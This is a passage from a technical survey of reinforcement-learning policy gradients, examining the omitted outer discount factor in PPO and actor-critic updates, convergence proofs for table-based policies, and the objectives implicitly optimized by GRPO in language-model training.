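Che and colleagues trained PPO on Ant, HalfCheetah, Swimmer and Walker for two million steps with ten random seeds. Directly restoring $\gamma^t$ lowered the final return, while the averaged correction matched uncorrected PPO. The averaged correction clearly beat uncorrected PPO on Point Mass from the DeepMind Control Suite and on Mountain Car Continuous, a Gym task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. Both corrections did slightly better than uncorrected PPO on a real robot arm, over three runs of three hours each.

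They also tested a simpler actor-critic that makes one update per batch. With averaging, it learned faster on CartPole and Mountain Car Continuous, and ended with a better policy on Mountain Car Continuous. On Acrobot, the corrected and uncorrected versions did about equally well.

To explain why only some tasks benefit, Che and colleagues measured how far the distribution of starting states was from the distribution of all visited states. If the two are close, discounting can't change the state distribution much. The comparison with PPO comes out as follows:

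| Task | Distance between starting and visited states | Averaged correction against uncorrected PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.06 | about equal |
| Walker | 0.06 | about equal |
| HalfCheetah | 0.10 | about equal |
| Point Mass | 0.27 | better |
| Swimmer | 0.28 | about equal |
| Mountain Car Continuous | 0.56 | better |

The pattern fits their explanation except on Swimmer, and they note that a large distance makes a large bias possible but doesn't guarantee it. With only six tasks, the evidence is suggestive at most. The discount factor was tuned separately for each algorithm. On Point Mass it was 0.99 for uncorrected PPO and 0.995 for the averaged version, so part of the gain there may come from the longer horizon. On Mountain Car Continuous, all versions used 0.995.

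Che and colleagues also constructed a task in which uncorrected methods learn nothing. The system alternates between two states forever, whatever the agent does. In the first state one action pays 1 and the other $-1$, and in the second state the payments are reversed. A single parameter sets the probability $p$ of the action that pays 1 in the first state. Since the agent starts there, its discounted return is

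$$(2p-1)(1 - \gamma + \gamma^2 - \cdots) = \frac{2p-1}{1+\gamma},$$

so it should always choose that action. But the mismatched update weights both states equally, and their contributions cancel exactly at every $p$. In the experiments the uncorrected agent never moved away from its initial policy at discounts from 0.3 to 0.9. Both corrected versions found the best policy, and the averaged one got there faster.

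Actions in this task don't affect later states, so Thomas's result applies and the update is the gradient of an objective, the average reward per step. That average is zero for every policy, so its gradient is also zero and using this update doesn't reduce the average reward.

### Learning rates, optimizers and penalties

Another possibility is that the omission does harm by itself, but other parts of the usual program hide it. Pan, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Estimation Bias in Policy Gradients for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied a plain policy gradient method instead of PPO. They started with a two-state task in which the agent has to choose $a_1$ in the first state and then $a_2$ in the second to earn a reward of 1. If the network can't tell the states apart, it uses the same probability $p$ of $a_1$ in both. The discounted return is then $\gamma p(1-p)$, with its best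 value at $p = 1/2$. The mismatched update is $\gamma(1-p) - p$, up to a positive factor, so training stops at

$$p = \frac{\gamma}{1+\gamma}, \qquad \text{with}\quad \frac{4\gamma}{(1+\gamma)^2}$$

of the best return. Pan and colleagues call this result much worse than the optimum, but at realistic discounts it isn't. The loss is 11 percent at $\gamma = 0.5$, 0.3 percent at 0.9 and 0.0025 percent at 0.99.

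The experiments used MuJoCo tasks with episodes of at most 200 steps, very small networks, and stochastic gradient descent, which moves the parameters by a fixed multiple of each estimated gradient. Leaving out the outer discount severely harmed performance on Inverted Pendulum, where a cart balances a pole, and on Reacher, where an arm reaches for a target. On three other tasks, both versions quickly got stuck at similar returns, so the comparison was not very informative.

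Pan and colleagues then added common techniques one at a time:

- Lowering the learning rate brought the two versions close together, at the price of slower learning early on.
- RMSProp and Adam, optimizers that scale each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, also reduced the difference. Momentum, which averages recent gradients without this scaling, hardly helped.
- A penalty on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new policies, a measure of how much the action probabilities have changed, made the results almost identical.

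Using RMSProp together with the penalty fixed the uncorrected method on both Inverted Pendulum and Reacher. This could explain why few people notice the omission, since standard programs use Adam and PPO limits policy changes through clipping.

However, none of these techniques corrects the update's direction. In the task with indistinguishable states, a lower learning rate leaves the resting point at $\gamma/(1+\gamma)$, and so does RMSProp, because rescaling an update of zero still gives zero. The KL penalty has zero gradient at the current policy, so it doesn't move the resting point either. In Nota and Thomas's shared-parameter task, where the update pushes every policy towards the worst one, smaller steps would only delay getting there. The techniques more plausibly help by preventing large, erratic steps that ruin a run before it gets near any resting point.

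Some of the harm may also come from step size. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the weights over a 200-step episode add up to about 87 with the outer discount and to 200 without it. Unless the program rescales the weights, the uncorrected version takes larger steps at the same learning rate. Halving the rate would then help it for reasons unrelated to the state distribution.

Pan and colleagues also started corrected and uncorrected training from the same policy and measured how far apart the resulting policies were. RMSProp and the penalty reduced the distance in all five tasks. Part of this reduction is automatic, since two policies kept near the same starting point are also near each other.

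### What newer experiments add

Wang and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison for the 2026 revision of their paper. They rescaled the $\gamma^t$ weights, which removes most of the difference in step size, and used plain stochastic gradient descent without entropy bonuses or gradient clipping, which should make any harm easier to see. They trained neural actor-critics with ten seeds on Acrobot and two small grid worlds, CliffWalking and FrozenLake, and scored them by discounted return.

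Neither version consistently did better. The two became more alike as $\gamma$ approached 1, and the difference between their estimated gradients generally shrank. At the smaller discounts, the uncorrected version could learn faster, as PPO had done on many of Zhang and colleagues' tasks. On CliffWalking, though, the corrected version improved faster at first in some settings. Removing Adam and the KL penalty therefore does not generally produce the severe harm that Pan and colleagues saw on two robots.

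Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO*, keep the outer discount in their analysis and acknowledge that PPO ignores it. Citing earlier experiments, they describe the omission as "not harmful." That is fair for most running robots, but not for the tasks with reversed rewards, and probably not for Mountain Car Continuous. They also say their theory works equally well with $\gamma = 1$, but this would remove the discount from the critic too, where the usual program keeps it.

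Their own experiments show that a different weighting error can noticeably hurt performance. Generalized advantage estimation averages predictions that look different numbers of steps ahead, giving less weight to longer ones. Where the data end, however, the longest prediction gets all the leftover weight. Correcting this substantially improved PPO on Lunar Lander, a task with a strong reward signal at the end of each episode.

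The largest network in the comparisons of corrected and uncorrected updates had two hidden layers of 512 units. Much larger networks might separate early and late situations more easily and so reduce interference, but none of these experiments tested that.

### What an undiscounted score can reveal

Most benchmark scores are undiscounted. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) points out that most agents optimize a different objective, and that the difference deserves more attention than it gets. This difference matters a great deal for the missing outer discount, because the uncorrected update weights states the same way an undiscounted score does.

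The choice of score makes little difference on the running tasks. A robot that earns a steady reward $r$ per step has an undiscounted return of $1{,}000r$ over a full episode and a discounted return of about $100r$ at $\gamma = 0.99$. Both scores rank the fastest steady runner first. Good results on these tasks are evidence that omitting the factor is harmless when the two goals agree, but not when they conflict.

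The reversed-reward tasks show how misleading the score can then be. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step for running forwards and $-1$ for running backwards, and the signs change after step 299. At $\gamma = 0.99$, always running forwards has a discounted return of about 90 and an undiscounted return of $-400$. For always running backwards, the returns are about $-90$ and $400$. If the network can't learn to turn around, an uncorrected update that settles on running backwards fails by the discounted score but succeeds by the undiscounted one. In the alternating two-state task, an undiscounted score couldn't reveal any failure, since all policies earn the same on average over every full cycle.

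The most informative results are therefore those in which a method won on a score that should have favoured its rival. PPO's wins over DisPPO in 8 of 12 tasks are good evidence of a real benefit, because the discounted score should have favoured DisPPO. Similarly, the averaged correction beat uncorrected PPO on Mountain Car Continuous by undiscounted return, which should have favoured uncorrected PPO. Che and colleagues found the same advantage there by discounted return. The drop in undiscounted returns on robots when $\gamma^t$ is restored would tell us little by itself about the discounted goal, but it is stronger evidence because discounted scores also fell.

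Castro recommends that papers state the discounts used in training and in evaluation. Papers on actor-critics would also have to state whether the actor's update includes the outer discount, since two programs with the same $\gamma$ can follow different updates. Programs can also start counting $t$ at different points. In Atari games, some libraries by default end an episode when the player loses a life, while others end it when the game is over. A program that restarts $t$ at each lost life would give full weight to the first moves of every life, while one that doesn't would give almost none to later lives.

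## Table-based policies that reach the optimum anyway

In the robot experiments, the mismatched update did well on some tasks and badly on others. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Wang and colleagues prove that for a policy stored as a table, with separate parameters for every state, the update converges to the highest possible discounted return if every state can be a starting state. This holds whether or not the update is the gradient of any objective.

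The table can hold either action probabilities or scores that a softmax converts into probabilities. Any constant learning rate works. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, the exact average update, and episodes that eventually end under every policy. If the task never ends, every policy must instead keep returning to every state.

The update weights states without discounting, but with a table-based policy it still ends at the optimum of the discounted return. A programmer who chose a small $\gamma$ only to make the critic easier to learn will therefore get a short-sighted policy.

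### Why the state weights hardly matter in a table

The proof builds on a more general result. Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2021), in *Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde*, studied the update

$$U(\theta, d) = \sum_s d(s) \sum_a Q_\gamma(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

where the weights $d(s)$ can be any non-negative numbers. The discounted state distribution gives the exact gradient, and the undiscounted one gives the mismatched update. For most other weights, too, $U$ is not a gradient.

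In a table-based policy, the term for state $s$ changes only the action probabilities in $s$, and it shifts them towards actions with higher values. The weight $d(s)$ affects the size of this shift but not its direction. Each update therefore improves the choice of action in some states without making it worse in any other, so it cannot lower the value of any state. Since the values never decrease and cannot exceed the optimal values, they converge.

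They could still converge to something below the optimum. In that case, some action in some state $s$ would keep a positive advantage forever, and each update would gain at least an amount proportional to $\eta_t\, d_t(s)$, where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate at update $t$. If these amounts add up to infinity, the value would grow without limit, which is impossible. The values therefore reach the optimum if

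$$\sum_{t} \eta_t\, d_t(s) = \infty \quad \text{for every state } s.$$

Laroche and Tachet des Combes show that this condition is also necessary for a general guarantee. If the total for some state is finite, reward differences can be so small that all the updates together don't move the policy far enough.

Wang and colleagues only had to check that the mismatched update meets the condition. Suppose an episode ends within $m$ steps with probability at least $1-\alpha$, from any state and under any policy. Episodes then last at most $m/(1-\alpha)$ steps on average. If a fraction $d_0(s)$ of them start in $s$, that state makes up at least $d_0(s)(1-\alpha)/m$ of all steps. Its weight never falls below this positive number, so the sum is infinite when the learning rate is constant.

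The weights matter so little because a table can represent a single policy that is best in every state. *Understanding Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2022) uses the same idea to explain why programs with replay buffers work. Replay in effect changes the distribution of starting states, and therefore the objective, but the same policy maximizes both objectives if the parameters can represent it. In Thomas's line task, by contrast, no setting of the one parameter was best in every state, so the weights determined how the policy traded off performance between states.

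### When a state drops out of training

The assumption about starting states is strong, and Laroche and Tachet des Combes call it unrealistic in most applications. Chess games, for example, always start from the same position.

A small task shows what can go wrong without it. In the starting state, the agent can either end the episode with a reward of 1 or move to a room for no reward. In the room, "left" gives a reward of 2, "right" gives 0, and both end the episode. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the best policy is to enter the room and choose left, for a discounted return of 1.8.

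If the table holds the probabilities themselves, and the agent starts with probability 0.2 of going on and 0.1 of choosing left in the room, going on is initially worth only 0.18, so training makes it less likely. Visits to the room make left more likely, but with small steps, the probability of going on reaches zero when the probability of left has risen only to about 0.15. From then on the room has no weight in the updates, and the agent earns 1 forever.

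The exact discounted gradient gets stuck in the same way, so restoring the outer discount would not help. If some episodes started in the room, the agent would eventually learn to choose left there, and going on would become the better choice.

Laroche and Tachet des Combes conclude that training often has to include states the current policy avoids. Their algorithm trains one policy to earn reward and another to explore, and updates on a mixture of experience from both. They also found that training can be far too slow on hard tasks if it merely satisfies the condition, so they recommend that each state's total weight grow at least in proportion to the number of updates.

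### How the mismatch affects speed

For softmax tables, Wang and colleagues calculated how fast the remaining error shrinks, assuming a constant learning rate $\eta$ and a single best action in every state. Let $d_\gamma$ and $d$ be the discounted and undiscounted state distributions under the best policy, both scaled to sum to 1. Let $\kappa$ be the sum of the discounted weights before scaling, $|\mathcal{A}|$ the number of actions and $|\mathcal{S}|$ the number of states. If $J^*$ is the best discounted return and $J_t$ the return after $t$ updates, then for large $t$

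$$\text{exact gradient:}\quad J^* - J_t \approx \frac{\kappa\,(|\mathcal{A}|-1)}{\eta\,|\mathcal{A}|\;t}\;|\mathcal{S}|,$$

$$\text{mismatched update:}\quad J^* - J_t \approx \frac{\kappa\,(|\mathcal{A}|-1)}{\eta\,|\mathcal{A}|\;t}\;\sum_s \frac{d_\gamma(s)}{d(s)}.$$

Dividing the second error by the first gives the average of $d_\gamma(s)/d(s)$ over all states. An average below 1 means the mismatched update is faster in the long run.

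The ratio comes from how slowly the probability of wrong actions falls in each state. Late in training, an action that loses $\delta$ in state $s$ has a probability of about $1/(\eta\, w(s)\, |\mathcal{A}|\, \delta\, t)$, where $w(s)$ is the state's weight in the update. Multiplying by $\delta$ gives the expected loss, so $\delta$ cancels. Multiplying by the state's weight in the discounted return, $\kappa\, d_\gamma(s)$, gives a contribution proportional to $d_\gamma(s)/w(s)$. This is the same for every state under the exact gradient, but under the mismatched update it is large for states that have a large weight in the discounted return and are rare in the training data.

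For a numerical example, take a task without end in which the best policy leads to state A with probability 0.8 and to state B with probability 0.2 at every step. Then $d$ is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, while $d_\gamma$ also depends on where runs start. The error of the mismatched update, divided by that of the exact gradient, is:

| $\gamma$ | 90% of runs start in A | 90% of runs start in B |
|---|---|---|
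| 0.5 | 0.91 | 1.66 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 1.13 |
| 0.99 | 0.998 | 1.013 |

With two actions, $\eta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, a policy trained with the exact gradient is about 0.020 short of the best return after 1,000 updates. With the mismatched update, the shortfall is about 0.018 if most runs start in A and 0.033 if most start in B. In the second case, B has 55 percent of the discounted weight but 20 percent of the training data.

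If the best policy visits all states equally often, the ratio is 1 for every discount factor, because the discounted weights sum to 1. The mismatch then causes no slowdown in the long run.

Wang and colleagues checked the formulas on two small tasks, varying the distribution of starting states as in this example. The errors approached the predicted values, and the mismatched update was faster in one case and slower in the other. The formulas cover only the last stretch of training and don't determine when it begins. They also compare the two updates at the same learning rate, so tuning each rate separately could change which update is faster.

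### Bounds for policies that share parameters

Once states share parameters, the argument from steady improvement fails, since a change that helps in one state can do harm in another. What Wang and colleagues can still prove is that the mismatched update stays close to the exact discounted gradient when $\gamma$ is close to 1. In episodic tasks, the two state distributions satisfy

$$\sum_s |d_\gamma(s) - d(s)| \;\le\; \frac{2m}{1-\alpha}\,(1-\gamma).$$

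If $G$ bounds the derivatives of the action probabilities and $R$ bounds the rewards, the difference between the two update directions, each averaged over its state distribution, is at most

$$\varepsilon = \frac{2\,G\,|\mathcal{A}|\,R\,m^2}{(1-\alpha)^2}\,(1-\gamma).$$

Similar bounds hold for tasks without end if every policy forgets its starting state quickly enough.

These bounds can be very loose. If every episode ends within 100 steps, $m$ can be 100 and $\alpha$ arbitrarily small, so the bound on the distance between the distributions is about $200(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ this is 2, the largest possible distance, so the bound excludes nothing. The actual distance at this $\gamma$ is about 0.25 for a single pass through 100 different states. The bound on the update is even looser for long episodes because it grows with the square of $m$.

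Wang and colleagues also assume that the gradient of the discounted return changes smoothly and that the learning rate is small enough. They then prove that, however long training runs, it keeps reaching points where the size of the exact gradient is at most $\varepsilon$ or arbitrarily close to $\varepsilon$.

This guarantee is much weaker than the one for tables, because a small gradient doesn't imply a good policy. The gradient of a logistic policy shrinks whenever one action becomes nearly certain, whether the action is good or bad. In Nota and Thomas's shared-parameter task, where training ends at the worst policy, the exact gradient also goes to zero.

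Sharing parameters across states can be harmless, though. Wang and colleagues also tried a policy with a single parameter on a windy 4-by-4 grid, where the agent has to reach one of two opposite corners. The parameter set how often the agent moved up or right instead of down or left, and it applied in every cell. The mismatched update reached the best return possible for such a policy faster than the exact gradient did.

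### The update as an approximate undiscounted gradient

Many programmers want to maximize the undiscounted return, so Nota treats the mismatched update as an approximation to the undiscounted gradient, as do Tang, Rowland and colleagues in *Taylor Expansions of Discount Factors* (2021).

Tang and colleagues start from an identity that relates values at two discount factors, $\gamma$ and a larger one, $\gamma'$:

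$$V_{\gamma'}(s_0) = V_\gamma(s_0) + (\gamma' - \gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 1} (\gamma')^{t-1}\, V_\gamma(s_t)\Big].$$

The policy affects the right-hand side through the values $V_\gamma$ and through the states it visits. Differentiating only the values, and treating the distribution of visited states as fixed, gives what they call a partial gradient:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} (\gamma')^t\, Q_\gamma(s_t,a_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

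This is the exact discounted gradient when $\gamma' = \gamma$ and the mismatched update when $\gamma' = 1$. The mismatched update leaves out the gain from changing how often the policy visits each state. Tang and colleagues argue that this is the part that is hard to estimate, because it requires predicting rewards far in the future, which the discount was meant to avoid.

The outer discount can also take values between these two extremes. Writing $\gamma'$ as $\gamma + (\gamma'-\gamma)$ and expanding its $t$-th power gives

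$$(\gamma')^t = \sum_{k=0}^{t} \binom{t}{k} (\gamma'-\gamma)^k\, \gamma^{t-k},$$

and keeping only the terms up to $k = K$ gives a weight between $\gamma^t$ and $(\gamma')^t$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\gamma' = 1$, the weight of step 100 is 0.37 for $K=0$, 0.74 for $K=1$ and 0.92 for $K=2$. On simulated robots, Tang and colleagues generally got better results with $K = 100$ and $\gamma' = 0.999$ than with ordinary PPO.

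Nota and Thomas's shared-parameter task shows that an update can be part of a gradient without being an ascent direction. The result at $\gamma' = 1$ also requires episodes to end in a terminal state. Many simulators instead stop after a fixed number of steps, whatever state the robot is in. Tang and colleagues suggest adding the time to the state, so that reaching the time limit counts as reaching a terminal state.

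Nota's guarantee for a rising $\gamma$ treats the missing part as an error in the undiscounted gradient. It relies on a theorem by Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, which allows an error at each update as long as its size is at most proportional to the learning rate. The learning rates $\alpha_i$ must add up to infinity while their squares have a finite sum. Because the error is at most proportional to $1-\gamma$, it is enough that

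$$\alpha_i \ge c\,(1-\gamma_i)$$

for some positive constant $c$. A fixed $\gamma$ below 1 breaks this condition sooner or later, because the learning rate goes to zero and the error need not.

With the schedule $\alpha_i = 1/i$ and $\gamma_i = 1 - 1/i$, the first 130 updates on the long version of the shared-parameter task would go in the wrong direction, and all later updates would go in the right one.

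The conclusion of Nota's paper refers to convergence to the optimal policy, but the method can stop at a local maximum, as ordinary gradient ascent can.

It is also possible to avoid the error altogether. Tosatto, Patterson and colleagues (2022), in *A Temporal-Difference Approach to Policy Gradient Estimation*, compute the discounted gradient from the starting states alone:

$$\nabla J_\gamma = \mathbb{E}_{s_0}\Big[\sum_a \nabla\pi_\theta(a \mid s_0)\,Q_\gamma(s_0,a) + \pi_\theta(a \mid s_0)\,\nabla Q_\gamma(s_0,a)\Big].$$

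A second critic, the gradient critic, learns $\nabla Q_\gamma$ by temporal differences, much as an ordinary critic learns values. Tosatto and colleagues prove that the resulting gradient estimate is unbiased however the program samples its data, provided that the critics can represent the true functions. But a gradient critic has to predict one number for every policy parameter, so a policy network with a million weights would require a critic with a million outputs.

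### One parameter or two

The two-state task in *Finite-Time Analysis of Importance-Corrected Momentum Actor-Critic over a Markovian Trajectory* allows a direct comparison of shared and separate parameters. In this task, $\gamma = 1/2$ and the action becomes the next state. Action 1 gives a reward of $-3/4$ in state 0 and $1/4$ in state 1, and one parameter sets its probability $p$ in both states.

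At $p = 1/2$, action 1 is worth $1/2$ less than action 0 in state 0, and $1/2$ more in state 1. The agent spends half its time in each state, so these differences cancel in the mismatched update. The discounted distribution gives state 0 a weight of $3/4$, because the agent starts there. With the factor $p(1-p) = 1/4$ from the logistic function, the two results are

$$\text{mismatched update:}\quad \tfrac14\Big[\tfrac12\cdot\big(-\tfrac12\big) + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12\Big] = 0,$$

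$$\text{discounted return:}\quad \tfrac14\Big[\tfrac34\cdot\big(-\tfrac12\big) + \tfrac14\cdot\tfrac12\Big] = -\tfrac1{16}.$$

The states push the shared parameter in opposite directions, and their weights determine which way it moves. In the paper's general bounds, collecting more steps per update reduces the other errors in the gradient estimate but does not remove this mismatch.

When each state has its own probability, the conflict disappears. Regardless of the rest of the policy, action 0 is better by at least $1/4$ in state 0, and action 1 is better by at least $1/4$ in state 1. The mismatched update therefore makes action 1 less likely in state 0 and more likely in state 1, and both probabilities approach the values that maximize the discounted return.

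With separate parameters, the agent learns to stay in state 0, which maximizes the discounted return at 0 but gives an average reward of 0. With the shared parameter and a start at $p = 0.6$, it instead learns to choose action 1 in every state, which maximizes the average reward.

Neural networks lie between these cases, because they share parameters but can usually distinguish states. Laroche and Tachet des Combes concede that Nota and Thomas's shared-parameter counterexample also applies to their own updates. They regard states that the policy cannot distinguish as a worst case, and conjecture that neural networks are flexible enough to avoid the problem.

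If the parameters can adjust the action probabilities in each state independently, the whole update is zero only where every visited state's contribution is zero. So if the mismatched update and the exact gradient both give every state some weight, they are zero at the same finite parameter settings.

But training can still head the wrong way. Suppose that in the two-state task the score for action 1 in state $s$ is $3w + w_s$, where both states share $w$ and each has its own $w_s$. This policy can represent the best behaviour in both states. From a start at $p = 0.6$ in each, the contributions of the two states to the update are about $-0.043$ and $0.079$. A contribution changes its own state's score by 10 times its size and the other state's score by 9 times its size. The score in state 0 therefore changes by

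$$10 \times (-0.043) + 9 \times 0.079 \approx 0.28$$

times the learning rate, although action 1 is the wrong choice there. As action 1 becomes more likely, the agent visits state 0 less and less, so the opposing pull fades. With small steps, training ends with action 1 in both states. The exact discounted gradient, from the same start, leads to the best discounted return.

The outcome therefore depends on how well a network can tell states apart, how strongly learning in one state changes behaviour in the others, and how often the conflicting states come up in the data. Zhang and colleagues' results on robots with reversed rewards show that interference between states can be severe in a small network that observes the time. Neither the theorem about tables nor the bounds near $\gamma = 1$ can rule out such interference in large networks.

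## Language models rewarded for correct answers

A common way to train language models to reason is to have them answer mathematics or programming problems. A program checks each final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. This training rarely uses discounting, so the outer discount is usually not a problem. But GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the most common algorithm for this training, divides by the spread of the rewards and by the length of each answer, and either division can produce an update that is not the gradient of any objective.

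### Why the missing factor usually equals 1

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the reward arrives after the last token. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the first token of a correct 500-token answer would get only $0.99^{500} \approx 0.007$ of the reward, so the opening steps of an argument would get almost no credit. With $\gamma = 1$, every token gets full credit and the omitted outer discount equals 1.

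GRPO implicitly sets $\gamma = 1$, because its formula contains no discount and gives every token of an answer the same advantage. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) note in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that DeepSeek used it to train DeepSeekMath and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, so the factor that most code omits was 1 in those runs. In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) treat the whole answer as a single action. Each episode then has only step 0, and $\gamma^0 = 1$ for any positive $\gamma$.

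In preference training, the reward comes instead from a reward model, which learns from people's comparisons of answers and then scores new ones. The standard objective, as Vojnovic and Yun write it, is the expected score of the complete answer minus a penalty for departing from a reference model, again with no discount. A PPO implementation of this objective still has a setting for $\gamma$, and only $\gamma = 1$ matches the objective.

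### GRPO step by step

PPO needs a critic, which adds a good deal of computation when the policy is a large language model. GRPO instead compares several answers to the same prompt:

1. Draw a prompt and sample a group of $n$ answers from the current model, often 8 or 16.
2. Give each answer $y_i$ a reward $r_i$.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward and divide by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}.$$

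If all the rewards are equal, every advantage is 0.

4. Assign $A_i$ to every token of answer $i$, and average over the answer's tokens, which divides its contribution by its length.
5. Update the model with PPO's clipped surrogate, minus a penalty for drifting from a reference model.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) shows that each of GRPO's two divisions introduces a bias, and proposes Dr. GRPO, which removes both. Subtracting the mean does not bias the gradient's direction when each reward depends only on its own answer. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that an answer's reward minus the group mean equals $(n-1)/n$ times its advantage in RLOO, and the learning rate can absorb that constant. RLOO is an older method that compares each answer with the average of the others and gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient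 of expected reward.

### The arcsine objective

Davis and Recht asked what GRPO maximizes when the reward depends only on whether an answer is right or wrong. Their analysis leaves out the division by length and the penalty, and it assumes one update per batch, so clipping has no effect.

Let $p$ be the probability that the model answers a given prompt correctly. The probability-weighted sum of $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)$ over the correct answers is $\nabla p$, because $\pi_\theta \nabla \log \pi_\theta = \nabla \pi_\theta$. The average of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ among correct answers is therefore $\nabla p/p$, and among wrong answers it is $-\nabla p/(1-p)$. In a very large group, the mean reward is $p$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. A correct answer then has the advantage $(1-p)/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ and a wrong one $-p/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The average update is

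$$p\cdot\frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\cdot\frac{\nabla p}{p} \;+\; (1-p)\cdot\frac{-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\cdot\frac{-\nabla p}{1-p} \;=\; \frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} \;=\; \nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\,\big).$$

This idealized GRPO maximizes the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ over many prompts. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2026) independently reached the same result in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*. They point out that statisticians use this transformation to make the noise in an estimated proportion about the same at every $p$.

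Rejection sampling, a simpler method, discards wrong answers and trains on the correct ones. If the program keeps sampling until it has a correct answer, the average update is $\nabla p/p$, the gradient of $\log p$. With a fixed number of samples, the objective is only close to $\log p$.

Both updates have the form $w(p)\,\nabla p$, and every update of this form has an objective for each prompt. Its cross-derivatives are

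$$\frac{\partial F_j}{\partial\theta_i} = w'(p)\,\frac{\partial p}{\partial\theta_i}\frac{\partial p}{\partial\theta_j} + w(p)\,\frac{\partial^2 p}{\partial\theta_i\,\partial\theta_j},$$

which stay the same when $i$ and $j$ trade places. The objective is the running integral of $w$. This argument breaks down once the weight depends on something other than $p$ that the parameters also control.

Thrampoulidis and colleagues explain that the arcsine objective stays the same throughout training, whereas the objective in DeepSeek's description of GRPO is a PPO-style surrogate that changes with every batch.

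*SeeUPO* (2026) argues that dividing by the standard deviation breaks convergence guarantees. With right-or-wrong rewards, this overstates the problem for the idealized update. That update is the gradient of the arcsine objective and has the usual convergence guarantees for that objective, though not for the average success rate.

### How much weight hard prompts get

In the large-group limit, GRPO multiplies $\nabla p$ by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This factor is about 10 for a prompt that the model solves 1 percent of the time and 2 for one that it solves half the time, so the harder prompt gets about five times the weight. A prompt that the model solves 99 percent of the time also gets a weight of about 10. Rejection sampling's limiting weight, $1/p$, gives extra weight only to hard prompts.

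The size of the update depends on both the weight and $\nabla p$, which is itself small at extreme success rates. If a single logistic parameter controls the success rate on each prompt, the plain gradient is about 25 times smaller at 1 percent than at 50 percent, and GRPO reduces this gap to a factor of 5.

Real groups are too small to produce the full effect. Bay and Yearick worked out the exact update for a group with $k$ correct answers:

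$$\frac{\sqrt{k(n-k)}}{n}\;\big(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-\big),$$

where $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the averages of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ over the group's correct and wrong answers. The fraction is the group's standard deviation. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, it is zero and the group contributes nothing. With eight answers per prompt, this happens 92 percent of the time at a success rate of 1 percent. On Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with measured success rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of such silent groups at 44 percent.

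Averaging their formula over $k$ gives the weight for any group size. For rejection sampling with $n$ samples, it is $(1-(1-p)^n)/p$. The weight of a prompt solved 1 percent of the time, relative to one solved half the time, is then:

| Answers per prompt | GRPO | Rejection sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 1.4 | 3.9 |
| 16 | 1.9 | 7.4 |
| 64 | 3.4 | 24 |
| no limit | 5.0 | 50 |

At every group size the weight depends on $p$ alone, so the update still has an objective, but that objective changes with $n$. With groups of two, GRPO maximizes the plain success rate. Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, proved that averaging over the correct answers among $n$ samples gives an unbiased gradient of

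$$-\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k},$$

the first $n$ terms of the series for $\log p$. More samples therefore improve the approximation to the logarithm as well as reducing noise. In an image-classification test that started from low success rates, REINFORCE made no meaningful progress even with 1,024 samples per image. Their method, with the same number of samples, closely tracked ordinary supervised training.

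Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these rescalings to the success rate itself. All of them have the same optimum if a model can learn to answer every prompt correctly, but the choice matters if it can't. Suppose two prompts are equally common, and a parameter $u$ between 0 and 1 sets their success rates to $0.1u$ and $0.6 - 0.15u$. The average success rate is highest at $u = 0$, at 30 percent. GRPO with very large groups leads to $u = 1$, where the model solves the first prompt 10 percent of the time and the second 45 percent, for an average of 27.5 percent. With groups of eight, the weight of a hard prompt can't exceed $\sqrt 7 \approx 2.6$, and training ends at $u = 0$.

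The extra weight can also be useful. In Bay and Yearick's simulation of training on 6,000 prompts, GRPO improved the hardest prompts while Dr. GRPO stalled on them. However, each prompt had its own parameter, so improving one could not make another worse.

Some changes to the weights move the optimum. Thrampoulidis and colleagues consider adding $\lambda$ times the entropy of the right-or-wrong outcome to the arcsine objective. For $\lambda$ above about 1.5, the maximum lies at a success rate below 1, so training would not reach perfect accuracy even on a prompt the model could master.

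### A penalty with a different gradient

GRPO's penalty for drifting from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is, for each sampled answer,

$$\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)} - 1.$$

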